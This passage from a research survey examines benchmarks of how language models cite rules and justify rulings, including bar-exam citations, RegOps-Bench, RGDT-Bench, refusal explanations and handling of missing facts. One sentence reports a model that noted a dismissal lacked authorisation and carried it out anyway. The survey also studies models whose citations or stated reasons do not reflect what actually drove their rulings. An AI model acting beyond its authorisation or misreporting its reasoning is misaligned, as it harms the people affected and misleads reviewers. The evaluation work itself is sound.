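| Antifragile AI | 81.2 | 92.4 | 70.8 | 50.9 |
| Unnamed model with built-in search | 70.9 | 83.0 | 53.6 | 48.9 |
| Anonymous company | 80.6 | 81.0 | 67.7 | 41.1 |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 68.2 |

The first four systems score almost the same on correct answers and differ mainly in how much they cite. Pharos Labs' assistant added roughly one extra reference for every five expected, whereas GPT-5.5 with web search added nearly one for each. The gap between loose and strict scores matters more further down the table. The unnamed model found the right article or annex 83% of the time, but the right part of it only 54%. Annex III lists eight areas in which an AI system can be high-risk, so someone checking a citation that says only "Annex III" still has to find which area applies.

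In the hard mode, each question followed a long conversation, and after the model answered, the user suggested that the answer might contain hallucinations. GPT-5.5 with web search fell from 89.7% to 82.3% on strict references, and the university lab's system fell from 66.0% to 51.3%. The unnamed model improved by about five points, perhaps because it could revise a poor first answer after the complaint.

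Some of the misses look like faults in the reference citations. One question is about the obligations for AI systems that interact directly with people, and any exceptions. Article 50.1 contains both, but the reference also includes Article 50.4, which covers deepfakes and some AI-generated text. All 16 answers (eight systems in two modes) missed at least one of the two. Another question is about whether a robot maker must register its product in the EU's database. Pharos Labs' assistant cited Article 49.1, which contains the duty to register, but lost marks because the reference is Article 71.1, under which the European Commission sets up the database. Two such questions barely change an average over the 98 that have expected references, but there may be others, since one person wrote the annotations and a second reviewed them.

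Virgolin and colleagues found that answer correctness and reference correctness were only weakly related across individual responses, with a correlation of 0.18. This may be partly because the best systems scored near the top on both measures, leaving little variation to correlate. Systems gave more wrong answers on harder questions but missed hardly any more references. They failed at least one criterion on 31% of the questions the annotator marked as hard and 17% of the easy ones, while the strict miss rate for references was 24% on hard questions and 23% on easy ones.

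### Right answers and wrong articles in Taiwan's bar exam

Liao scored each answer on the same two measures, using 238 four-option questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar examinations, 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. He took the right option and the governing provision for each question from two commercial solution manuals and checked them against the official database of laws. Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.6 Flash each answered every question five times. The main prompt requested step-by-step reasoning and didn't mention citations, but the models cited articles in most of their answers.

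Each answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model chose the right option and whether it cited the reference provision at least once. Each row below gives the percentage of one model's answers in each group.

| Model and subject | Right option, reference cited | Right option, reference missed | Wrong option, reference cited | Wrong option, reference missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
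| Gemma, criminal | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama, criminal | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, criminal | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen, criminal | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemma, civil | 8.2 | 63.1 | 2.7 | 26.0 |
| Llama, civil | 2.0 | 40.5 | 5.6 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, civil | 4.4 | 32.7 | 3.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen, civil | 41.1 | 33.6 | 12.1 | 13.2 |

In criminal law, 24.0% to 42.4% of answers chose the right option but missed the reference provision, and 15.2% to 21.7% chose the wrong option but cited the provision. Liao concludes that a benchmark has to report results for the option and the citation together, because a test that scores only the option counts answers in the first group as complete successes.

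In criminal law, the table shows that models cited the reference provision about as often when they chose a wrong option as when they chose the right one, so a correct citation was almost no evidence of a correct answer. Gemma cited the reference provision in 34% of its right answers and 42% of its wrong ones. The figures were 40% and 40% for Llama, 39% and 36% for GPT-4o mini, and 65% and 67% for Qwen. One likely reason is that the facts of a criminal case often make the relevant offence obvious, while the difficulty is in applying the article to them.

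The second column overstates the number of bad citations because it includes answers that cited nothing, and the prompt hadn't asked for a citation. If we count only answers that cited other provisions and not the reference, 18.0% to 27.1% of the criminal-law answers were right but cited the wrong articles. *LegalCiteBench* separates the two kinds of failure with a "misleading answer rate", the share of low-scoring responses that name a specific authority instead of admitting uncertainty. By a similar calculation, when GPT-4o mini's civil-law answers missed the reference provision, they named a different one about 89% of the time.

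The wrong citations in Gemma's correct civil-law answers looked convincing. All 548 had the proper form of a statutory citation, and 42.2% were within 50 articles of the right number. The citations also changed between runs. On one question, Gemma chose the right option in all five runs but never cited the governing provision, Article 1146 of the Civil Code. It cited Articles 1101, 1122 and 1123 in the first run and Articles 1103, 1129 and 1130 in the second. Seven of the ten possible pairs of runs had no article in common, so Gemma probably didn't use the cited articles to choose the right option.

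Liao then added one sentence to the civil-law prompt, telling the model that if it was unsure of an exact article number, it could reason without naming one. The share of answers with an article citation fell to about 5% in three of the models, and accuracy hardly changed:

| Model | Accuracy, before | After | Answers citing an article, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 74.7 | 72.4 | 96.4 | 57.3 |
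| GPT-4o mini | 37.1 | 38.0 | 89.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama | 42.5 | 42.5 | 79.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemma | 71.3 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 5.3 |

Among the three models that nearly stopped citing articles, 85.7% of the answers without an article number still referred to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". The sentence led these models to omit most article numbers, which a grader can check, but changed little else in their answers.

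The models may still have been using legal rules, because the prompts didn't include the statutes and a model could remember what a law says without remembering its number. Liao also gave the models the facts without the options and asked for up to three governing provisions. Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o mini found the right one for only 5% to 7% of the civil-law questions. Qwen found it for 42%, and it was also the model that kept citing most often after the extra sentence. Much of what the study measures is therefore memory for article numbers. A model given the travel handbook can look up the rule numbers, so forgetting them wouldn't explain why it cites R3 when it means R1.

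Multiple choice probably widens the gap, since a model can eliminate three options without identifying the governing rule. Strict matching probably widens it too, because the reference is usually the single most directly applicable provision, and citing another relevant article counts as a miss. The four models are also weak by current standards, and Liao leaves open whether the best reasoning models would do better.

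CrossLex found a similar gap in much newer models, with nearly perfect answers but low joint scores. Part of this is explained by how Yang and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited authorities consistent with the permitted sources. This filter makes high accuracy almost certain for the next models from the same companies. It should also have favoured questions with easy citations, so the low joint scores suggest that the final scoring required more complete citations than the filter did.

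### Citations that follow cross-references

A rule often depends on another rule in a different document. For example, a statute may impose an obligation, a decree may set its conditions, and a notice may supply the amounts. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) introduces RegOps-Bench, which tests whether a model can cite the whole chain of rules. The benchmark has 231 questions about Korean government research funding and 12 regulatory documents in five tiers: statutes, enforcement decrees, ministerial rules, administrative notices and a practitioner's manual. Three of the documents are distractors that share vocabulary with the others but don't govern any of the questions.

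In one question, a research institution with an overseas partner asks whether it needs permission to change a project's budget, and whether the answer is the same if the money runs short only because exchange rates have moved. Article 28 of the cost standards requires prior approval under Article 73, and both articles make an exception for exchange-rate changes, so the reference citation includes both. A model that cited only Article 28 could still give the right ruling, but a reader would have to follow the reference to Article 73 to see what kinds of change need approval.

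Experts could disagree endlessly about where such a chain should stop. Ju and Lee settle it with four fixed rules:

- Every citation set starts from the document that controls the subject, which is the cost standards by default and the VAT Act for tax questions.
- Where parallel articles cover government institutes, universities, other non-profit bodies and companies, the set includes all of them, along with any provisions that an article incorporates by reference.
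- A question that turns on an exception also needs the article on prior approval.
- A question that involves a sanction also needs the articles on settling accounts and on disqualification.

A similar convention for the travel handbook might require a ruling on any late claim to cite both R3 and R4, and a ruling on any hotel above the limit to cite both R1 and R2. A refusal for lateness could then not cite R3 alone. Two annotators who follow the convention will write the same citation set, but that doesn't show that a sensible practitioner would want every rule in it.

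Four practitioners reviewed 60 of the questions. No two agreed that a rule was missing from any question's reference citations. But at least two found unnecessary rules in the citations for 25.5% of the 47 questions written by Gemini 3 Flash, and for none of the 13 from an official list of frequently asked questions. The fixed rules may well be the cause, since they add whole groups of articles whenever a question has a certain feature. On the affected questions, a model that cites only what the answer needs loses recall.

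This also affects the benchmark's main result. Ju and Lee divide the questions into four levels, from a lookup in a single article to conditional questions that span several documents. With their own system and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the citation F1 fell from 79.0 on the first level to 34.7 on the fourth. They present this as evidence that models struggle with long chains of references. The score fell from 87.3 to 30.3 on the machine-written questions, but rose from 47.3 to 53.2 on the 56 official ones. Only 10 official questions are at the first level and 11 at the fourth, so the comparison is rough, but they show no sign of the steep decline. The machine-written questions at the fourth level have 6.7 reference articles on average, against 3.6 for the official ones, and some of the extra articles may be among those the practitioners thought unnecessary.

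### Tying each claim to a rule

Language models usually write an answer and then list their sources. Ju and Lee describe their system as preventing this "writing first, citing later". The model must first fill in a structured form whose headings are rule identifiers, putting every claim under the rule that supports it, and only then write the answer. The table compares this method with the usual one, using the same retrieved articles for both.

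| Model | Where the citations go | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | Listed at the end | 40.0 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Each claim under a rule | 57.1 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Listed at the end | 57.0 | 56.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Each claim under a rule | 68.0 | 53.6 | 54.9 |

The form made both models more selective. Precision rose by 17 points for the small model and 11 for the larger one, while recall fell by about 5 and 3. Ju and Lee consider this a good trade because they think a false citation does more harm than a missing one. That is reasonable for an assistant whose users will look up each rule, but less convincing when the missing rule contains the exception that would reverse the ruling, as R2 does for the $260 hotel.

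The form may not account for all of the improvement, because the longer prompt used with it also includes a summary of the question's topic and conditions and an instruction to look for exceptions. To isolate the form's effect, Ju and Lee would need to keep both and change only the position of the citations.

Even a model that cites perfectly can't recover an article that the search never found. For 54% of the Korean questions, the top ten articles in Ju and Lee's search did not include the full reference citation. On 100 questions derived from HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules, every search method they tried found at least 90% of the reference rules in its top ten results, compared with 35% to 64% on the Korean regulations. The HIPAA rules in that set mostly stand alone, so a search for text that resembles the question finds the right one. The Korean chains lead to articles that may share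 little wording with the question.

On HIPAA, only the search scores were near the maximum. The citation F1 of complete systems ranged from 48 to 85, and the version with claims under rule identifiers did best. But its HIPAA prompt, unlike the ordinary prompt, also told the model to cite as little as possible and to treat one rule per question as the default. Because one rule is usually enough on this set, that instruction alone could account for much of the gain.

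### Teaching models to cite clauses

Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment in Language Models with Policy Reasoning Traces*, try to improve citations by giving models worked reasoning to imitate. Expert explanations of how a case violates or satisfies particular clauses are expensive, so they use generated ones. According to a separate paper by Cisneros-Velarde, strong reasoning models write these explanations for an existing set of policy cases, and another model is then given some of them as examples in its prompt or trained on them.

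In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi report the best results up to that time on HIPAA and on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation. They also found that models with access to the traces cited policy clauses more accurately and drew on the traces heavily in their own chains of thought.

One would expect rulings and citations to improve together whether models learned from the traces to apply clauses or learned ruling and citing as two separate habits. A useful control would be to give the model traces with correct rulings but shuffled clause numbers. If the rulings were still as accurate, the citations in the original traces had not improved them.

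### Whether a citation reveals the reasoning

Evaluators score citations in the hope that a model which names the right rule has probably used it. Liao's results give this some support. On civil-law questions where Qwen could name the governing provision when asked directly, 23% of its correct answers to the full question left that provision out, compared with 64% where it couldn't. So Qwen's citations at least reflect what it knows about the law, although it could know a rule without relying on it.

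The usual objection is that a model can choose a ruling first and add a citation afterwards. Liao's one-sentence experiment is consistent with this, since removing the citations barely changed the answers. Ju and Lee's form makes the model write the rules before the answer, but the model can still put a claim from memory under a plausible heading, and the form doesn't check whether the rule supports the claim.

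A model can also copy a citation from the text it receives. In one version of their test, Ju and Lee gave the 35-billion-parameter model only the articles in the reference citation. With the ordinary prompt, its citation precision was 100%, because it had no wrong articles to cite. Precision fell to 82% when they added related but irrelevant articles. The extreme case is keyword search in *Policy-as-Skill*, which found nearly all the expected policy references but got most of the rulings wrong. A citation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong rules the model could have chosen. The regenold challenge can't report that number for its contestants, because Virgolin and colleagues let them keep their retrieved text private, in case disclosure discouraged them from entering.

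A wrong citation is probably better evidence than a right one. If the policy is in the prompt and the reference citation is sound, a model that cites an irrelevant rule has either reasoned badly or misreported its reasoning, and both would mislead a reviewer. A model can cite the right rule by reasoning carefully, guessing or copying. It can even cite the right rule and decide to ignore it. In the handbook tests by Panavas and colleagues, GPT-5.5 noted that a dismissal lacked authorisation and carried it out anyway.

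Changing the rule, as those handbook tests do, is a more direct test than reading the citation. Suppose an employee without approval submits a claim for a $260 hotel, and a model refuses to pay it in full, citing R1 and R2. The test's makers can raise the limit in R1 to $300 and submit the same claim again. A model that was applying R1 will now approve it. If the model refuses again and still cites R1, it isn't following the rule it cites.

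## Whether correct rulings come with complete reasons

A grader can check the reasons a model gives for its ruling instead of changing a rule and asking again. In the insurance example from Zhao and colleagues, a model correctly refused a claim but cited a deadline that had been waived, when the real ground was lack of coverage. A customer who appealed by showing the waiver would expect to win, but would lose for lack of coverage, which nobody had mentioned.

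Zhao and colleagues built RGDT-Bench, released in September 2026, to measure how often correct rulings come with incomplete reasons.

### How RGDT-Bench checks the reasons

The benchmark has 452 cases, which Zhao and colleagues took from four existing datasets.

| Task | Cases | What the model decides | What its reasons must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 94 | A question such as whether a buyer can reclaim VAT | Grounds that justify the answer |
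| Contract | 108 | Whether a contract meets a list of conditions | A judgment on each of two to six conditions |
| Regulation | 132 | Whether somebody qualifies under official rules | A judgment on each of one to seven conditions |
| Transaction | 118 | Whether a basketball deal follows the league's rules | The right deal, an accepted rule and facts that support the judgment |

Each case has a hidden reference record. It lists the conditions the model must judge, the correct judgment on each, the rules and evidence supporting that judgment, and how the judgments combine into a ruling.

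Six open-weight models answered every prompt 16 times. Their final output was only a label, such as "positive" or "insufficient evidence", so the reasons had to come from the reasoning trace, which a model writes before it answers. GPT-5.6 Sol read each trace and extracted which conditions the model had judged, how it had judged them, and on what grounds. It couldn't see the reference record or the final label, so it couldn't use the right answer to fill gaps in the trace.

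An ordinary program then compared the extracted claims with the reference record, using five checks:

- **Rule use:** each judgment relies on the rules that govern it.
- **Conditions:** the trace judges every required condition, and judges it correctly.
- **Evidence:** the facts of the case support each judgment.
- **Combination:** the trace combines all the required judgments in the way the policy prescribes.
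- **Outcome:** the final label matches the reference ruling.

The reasons are complete only if the answer passes all five. The main score is the share of correct answers that fail:

gap = correct answers with incomplete reasons / correct answers whose reasons the program could check

A model can't lower its gap just by getting more rulings right, because wrong rulings don't enter the formula.

### How often the reasons fell short

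The average gap was 40.2%.

| Model | Correct rulings (%) | Complete reasons, all answers (%) | Gap (%) | Gap without the combination check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 43.9 | 10.7 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 49.1 | 26.1 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4 | 47.9 | 36.7 | 32.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7 | 56.3 | 28.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8 | 63.5 | 25.4 | 22.2 |
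| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7 | 66.6 | 24.8 | 17.5 |

The two DeepSeek models, which are old and got most rulings wrong, raise the average. Without them, the average would be about 29%. The larger model in each family also has the smaller gap, so the best commercial models, which Zhao and colleagues didn't test this way, may well do better.

In about half of the incomplete answers, only the support for the judgments was at fault, with 31.8% failing only the rule check and 20.0% only the evidence check. About a third (32.3%) misjudged or left out a condition, as the model that overlooked the waiver did. Multiplying that figure by 40.2%, the average share of correct answers that were incomplete, suggests that roughly 13% of correct answers had this fault. The estimate is crude because the mix of failures differs between models, but it is probably a better guide than 40.2% to how often a model is right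 despite misunderstanding the case.

In one of these failures, eligibility requires both medical treatment and a likely discharge for disability, and the file shows only that the applicant's father served in the army and lost a leg. The model correctly answered "insufficient evidence" because nothing showed that he had received treatment, but it treated the discharge as settled: "He lost a leg, likely discharged." If the family sent proof of treatment, this model would probably approve the application with no evidence of a discharge.

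Zhao and colleagues told the models to cover everything, including conditions that could no longer affect the ruling. The average gap fell from 40.1% to 38.1% when the models could write freely, and to 38.8% when they filled in a form. Either the models mostly ignored the instruction or they were making mistakes that writing more doesn't fix. Replacing short extracts with longer ones in the contract and basketball cases lowered the share of answers with complete reasons by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

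To check the automatic labels, three legal professionals reviewed 720 answers. Their combined judgment matched the program's on 87.08% of them, ranging from 79% on basketball deals to 98% on contracts. Using the human labels changed each task's gap by less than two points. The reviewers' agreement with the program shows that it applies its definition of completeness fairly well. But the definition could still be too strict, because they worked from the same reference records and requirements as the program.

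### Spotting incomplete reasons without the reference

A company that uses a model on real claims has no reference record, so it would need an evaluator that can spot incomplete reasons without one. Zhao and colleagues compared evaluators by AUROC, the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen complete answer higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect evaluator.

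The tests covered eighteen existing evaluators: fifteen LLM judges and three reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Among correct answers, the best evaluator reached only 57.26%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, reached 55.99%. Three judges gave the answer about the lost leg a 90% to 98% chance of being complete.

A reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained on their completeness labels scored 69.24%. The same model trained only on whether rulings were correct scored 58.87%, so the completeness labels clearly helped. The model still wasn't reliable enough, since it caught only about a third of the incomplete answers while passing 84% of the complete ones. It was also of limited use for choosing between answers. When it picked the best of 16, the reasons were complete 60.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a random pick and 59.5% for the model trained on correctness.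 The difference between the two trained models is small enough to be chance.

### When a short argument is enough

Some of the answers RGDT-Bench marks as incomplete are good arguments. In one contract case, the answer is negative if the contract contradicts any of three conditions. A model judged all three correctly, found that the contract contradicted one, and answered "negative". The scoring program marked its reasons as incomplete because the model didn't mention the other two conditions when it combined its judgments.

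Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is stricter than a valid proof requires. Dropping the combination check, which would let the contract answer pass, lowers the average gap to 35.7%. That gap could include short arguments that never reach some of the conditions, but these don't seem to be the main problem. In their count of failures, 391 answers left out a required condition and 1,237 misjudged one.

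Reporting omissions and mistakes separately would help. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) does this for court cases by having lawyers mark whether an answer addresses each issue and, if so, whether it reaches the right conclusion.

Full coverage matters less for approvals, because justifying an approval usually requires it. To approve a hotel claim, a model has to show that both the price and the filing date are acceptable. One failed requirement is enough to refuse a claim, so a model can justify a refusal without giving every reason that applies.

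The law often lets decision-makers give only the reasons needed for the result. In INS v. Bagamasbad (1976), an immigration judge had used his discretion to refuse an application without deciding whether the applicant was eligible. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this approach, citing the general rule that courts and agencies needn't make findings that are unnecessary to the result.

A second ground becomes valuable when somebody appeals. In the San Pedro case, reported by FindLaw, an immigration judge found that San Pedro didn't qualify for a waiver, and added that he would have refused it anyway because the unfavourable factors outweighed the favourable ones. The appeal court decided that reviewing the first ground would be futile, since the second was enough to refuse the waiver. Appeals can also remove a ground from consideration. In another immigration case, the Second Circuit, a US appeals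 court, didn't consider one of the original judge's findings because the appeals board hadn't affirmed it.

Suppose the travel company refuses a late claim for a $260 hotel and mentions only the deadline. The employee then proves they were on medical leave. If the company now objects that the hotel lacked prior approval, it may be right, but it will seem to be inventing excuses. A US rule on disability claims, published by GovInfo, quotes a court that criticised a benefit plan for reasons that were "shifting and inconsistent as well as illogical".

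Audits also need full reasons. If a model stops at the first failed requirement, its refusals will contain few judgments about waivers, so an auditor can't tell whether it handles waivers properly. The company could ask for full reasons on a sample of claims and keep everyday refusals short.

Even then, a complete trace isn't a good refusal letter. US law requires benefit plans to explain refusals in terms the participant can understand, according to the Federal Register's *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 Rules and Regulations for Administration* (2000). RGDT-Bench scores working notes, which are not written for the claimant.

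### Advice that leads to another refusal

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tests whether an explanation of a refusal could help a claimant work out what to do next, which is what claimants mostly want to know. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and owns a suitable home. Either fact bars it under the US rules. Gemma 4 12B explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

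An explanation passes Arunkumar's test if some change to the facts it names would reverse the refusal, without changing what the person asked for. When there are several independent grounds for refusal, the explanation has to name at least one fact from each:

passes = the changeable facts it names include at least one from every ground

Here the grounds are {assets} and {home}, so naming the assets alone fails. If two grounds share a fact, naming that one fact can be enough.

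Arunkumar encoded seven rule systems as programs, including food assistance, student aid and permissions on computer systems. The program decides each case and the language model only explains the decision. In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had two or more grounds, no single correct ground was enough to reverse it at least 95% of the time. (These figures count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how common the problem is among real applicants.)

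Twenty models then explained up to 420 refusals each. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed. The frontier models are three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI.

| Grounds for refusal | 11 small open models | Same models, told to name every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 59 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
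| 3 | 33 | 71 | 92 | 98 |
| 4 or more | 12 | 43 | 76 | 84 |

Checking whether the stated reason was true didn't reveal the failures. For refusals with several grounds, that check had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Explanations that named one ground in full still failed 37% of the time.

Telling the models to name every rule helped far more here than a similar instruction did in RGDT-Bench. This is probably because Arunkumar's default prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, which encouraged models to leave out grounds they could have listed. The traces in RGDT-Bench had no length limit, and many of their faults were wrong judgments or missing support.

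LLM judges also did better when asked whether acting on the reasons would work than when asked whether the reasons were correct. GPT-6 Luna's AUROC was 0.97 on the first question and 0.62 on the second. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 0.67 on the first question, so a company would have to test its judge on cases with computed answers before relying on it.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee good advice, because an explanation may name the right fact but suggest the wrong change. Arunkumar had 13 models address the applicant directly, then applied the exact changes they proposed. Depending on the model, 37% to 95% of the explanations passed the test, but the proposed changes reversed the refusal in 8% to 56% of cases.

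Completeness and useful advice can also conflict. According to US guidance on credit refusals, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but an applicant with five independent grounds against them needs to know about all five. When Arunkumar treated facts such as citizenship as fixed, applicants could do nothing to reverse 45% to 86% of the refusals with several grounds in the three benefit systems. The most useful explanation would tell these applicants not to reapply, but Arunkumar didn't measure whether models do this.

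### Stated reasons and actual causes

A model can give complete reasons that didn't produce its ruling. It might refuse a claim because of the claimant's name, then give a full and correct account of the deadline, the waiver and the coverage. RGDT-Bench would count those reasons as complete. Research on what causes a model's answers uses "complete" differently. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that didn't.

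Researchers usually look for the causes of a model's answer by changing the case and seeing whether the answer changes. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 facts. The models matched each client with a financial adviser and named three facts as the most influential. The researchers then changed one fact at a time. In 57.6% of answers, changing some fact the model hadn't named altered its choice more often than changing the weakest of the three it had named.

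That result probably sounds worse than it is. It compares the strongest of 15 unnamed facts with the weakest of three named ones, and each score comes from only three trials, so chance alone would produce some mismatches. Across all the models, the facts they named more often also tended to matter more (rank correlation 0.90). The explanations seem informative on average but unreliable for any one client.

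Changing one fact at a time can also miss the reasons for a ruling when each is enough on its own. Suppose a model refuses a $260 hotel claim that is late and has neither approval nor medical leave. Correcting only the date or only the price doesn't change the ruling, so by this test neither fact mattered, although each is a sound ground for refusal. Pawar and colleagues also ran the opposite test, which keeps one fact and hides the others. If the model still refused when it could see only the facts about lateness, those facts would count as sufficient.

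These tests can rank explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for. For example, an employee who wants to know whether correcting the date would help needs the test that changes the date, while an auditor who wants to know whether lateness was enough for the model to refuse needs the test that hides everything else.

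When a model's output flags a missing fact, a tester can add the fact and run the case again. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using small, older open models that chose between short profiles. One model rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film.

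With three models and four options, supplying the fact a model had flagged as missing changed its choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile. The effect wasn't significant with three other models, or with the original three models and six options. With six options, an irrelevant sentence also changed the choice more when Rastogi added it to the flagged profile than when he added it to an unflagged one. In about 32% of the specific flags, the fact flagged as missing was already in the profile.

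## Experiments that leave out a fact the ruling needs

People often leave a fact out of a claim because they don't know that it matters. A model should then withhold its ruling and name the fact it needs, but it may guess the fact instead. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which models silently assumed a value for the missing information 41.1% of the time. Rastogi found that models also make the opposite mistake, flagging facts as missing when the profile already contains them.

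To measure both mistakes, researchers take a case that the policy settles, remove a decisive fact, and compare the model's answers on the two versions. They know which flag is correct because they removed the fact themselves.

### Choosing the fact to remove

Suppose the $260 hotel claim includes the sentence "Her manager approved the price before the trip." Removing that sentence makes the claim underdetermined. The ruling on a $180 claim stays the same without it because R2 never applies, so that claim is a useful control. A model that flags the $180 claim too is reacting to a missing approval, whether or not the ruling depends on it.

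The rest of the case must not give the fact away. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* removes requirements from programming and database tasks. It checks for giveaways by keeping a task only if agents that can't ask questions pass it less than 5% of the time. At least one model must also pass the task at least 85% of the time when it has all the missing information. The 5% limit wouldn't work for a yes-or-no ruling, because a model can guess the answer. For the travel handbook, the test makers could run the reference program with each possible value of the missing fact, then have a few people try to infer the fact from the remaining text.

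### Asking a question or giving a conditional answer

Two older datasets established the main alternatives to a plain yes or no. *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of them, ShARC, in which the right response may be a follow-up question. In one example, someone working in Canada asks whether they still have to pay UK National Insurance. The rule requires payment only for the first 52 weeks abroad, so the model should ask whether they have been away that long.

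To build ShARC, annotators asked follow-up questions and a program answered yes or no at random. Other annotators filled in the remaining branches so that the data would cover every path through each rule. This produced 32,436 training and test items from 948 short rule texts. The best complete system in the paper chose the right type of response 61.9% of the time. In a small user study, people who only answered an assistant's follow-up questions reached the right conclusion 93% of the time, compared with 68% for people who read the rule themselves. One weakness of the data, reported in *Neural Conversational QA* (2019), is that the last follow-up answer matches the final yes or no in 74.6% of the relevant training items.

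In *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), models state what the answer depends on instead of asking about it. In one example, a widow wants to know whether she can get help with funeral costs. The answer is yes if she is arranging the funeral in the UK, and no if another close relative of her husband is in work. The model must give the answers and select the conditions from the policy text. The score multiplies the answer match by the F1 of the conditions, much as the softer joint score does with citations.

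Under this scoring, the systems did best overall when they never gave a condition. About 23% of the 3,427 questions have a conditional answer, and an unnecessary condition on any other question reduces its score to zero. On the questions with conditional answers, the best system scored 45.2% for the answers alone and 4.7% when the conditions counted too, while people scored 74.7% and 48.3%. These systems are far weaker than current models, but the incentive to leave out conditions would be the same today.

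### Unstated facts as false or unknown

The right answer to an incomplete case depends on how the company treats unstated facts. If the company treats an unstated approval as absent, the exception in R2 fails and the company refuses to pay the $260 in full. If it treats an unstated approval as unknown, it has to ask. Logicians call these the closed-world and open-world assumptions.

Many organisations need to treat some blank fields as a "no" and others as unknown. Suppose the travel company's claims system logs every approval, but only the personnel department has records of medical leave. A blank approval field then means nobody approved the price, while a blank leave field means nobody has checked. The company should refuse the $260 hotel, but ask about leave if an employee files 45 days after a trip. Voboril reports a similar case at the Austrian bank, where most of the "missing information"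 results came from references to documents the model couldn't open.

Existing tests differ in how they treat unstated facts. Xiao and Cai point out that the rules in SARA, the set of US tax cases, treat an exception as absent unless something proves it. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) treat unstated facts as unknown in their test on unemployment claims. A model that used either convention on both tests would lose marks on one of them even if it read every rule correctly, so each benchmark needs to state its convention in the prompt.

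In *Know Your Limits* (2026), most disagreements between human annotators were about whether a legal text supported a conclusion or left it open. Language models tended to add an assumption and draw the conclusion, while formal logic programs tended to leave the question open.

In real procedures, the convention comes partly from the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact isn't proved. Italian criminal law requires a judge to acquit when the evidence is missing, insufficient or contradictory, a rule that *Logical Judges Challenge Human Judges on the Strange Case of B.C.-Valjean* (2020) compares to the closed-world assumption. In a dispute over unemployment benefits, silence about the worker's conduct helps the worker if the employer must prove misconduct, but silence about why the worker quit hurts them if they must show a good reason for quitting.

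But the burden of proof normally decides a case only after both sides have had a chance to supply evidence. The travel company could ask about the approval when the claim arrives and refuse the claim two weeks later if the employee hasn't replied. Both rulings would be correct at the time. Benchmark designers should therefore specify whether the time for gathering facts is over, as well as how to treat an unstated fact.

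*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models follow a convention once the prompt states it. It presents each of 320 scenarios under the open-world, closed-world and mixed conventions, with the same facts and rules. In one scenario, a software service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval, but the record mentions only the tests. The convention changes the answer in 192 of the scenarios. The strictest score, in the third column below, is the percentage of those 192 for which a model answered all three versions correctly. The last column, from a variant in which the model approves, denies or asks for information, shows how often a model asked when the stated convention already required a denial.

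| Model | All answers correct (%) | All three versions correct (%) | Unnecessary requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 21.1 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 39.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 45.6 |

A program that always treated missing facts as false would get 70% of the answers right but would never get all three versions of those 192 scenarios right. The mixed convention was the hardest for the models. The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium were right every time it left a missing fact unknown, but only 50% to 62% of the time when it made the fact false. They were too reluctant to treat a missing fact as false, even when the prompt told them to.

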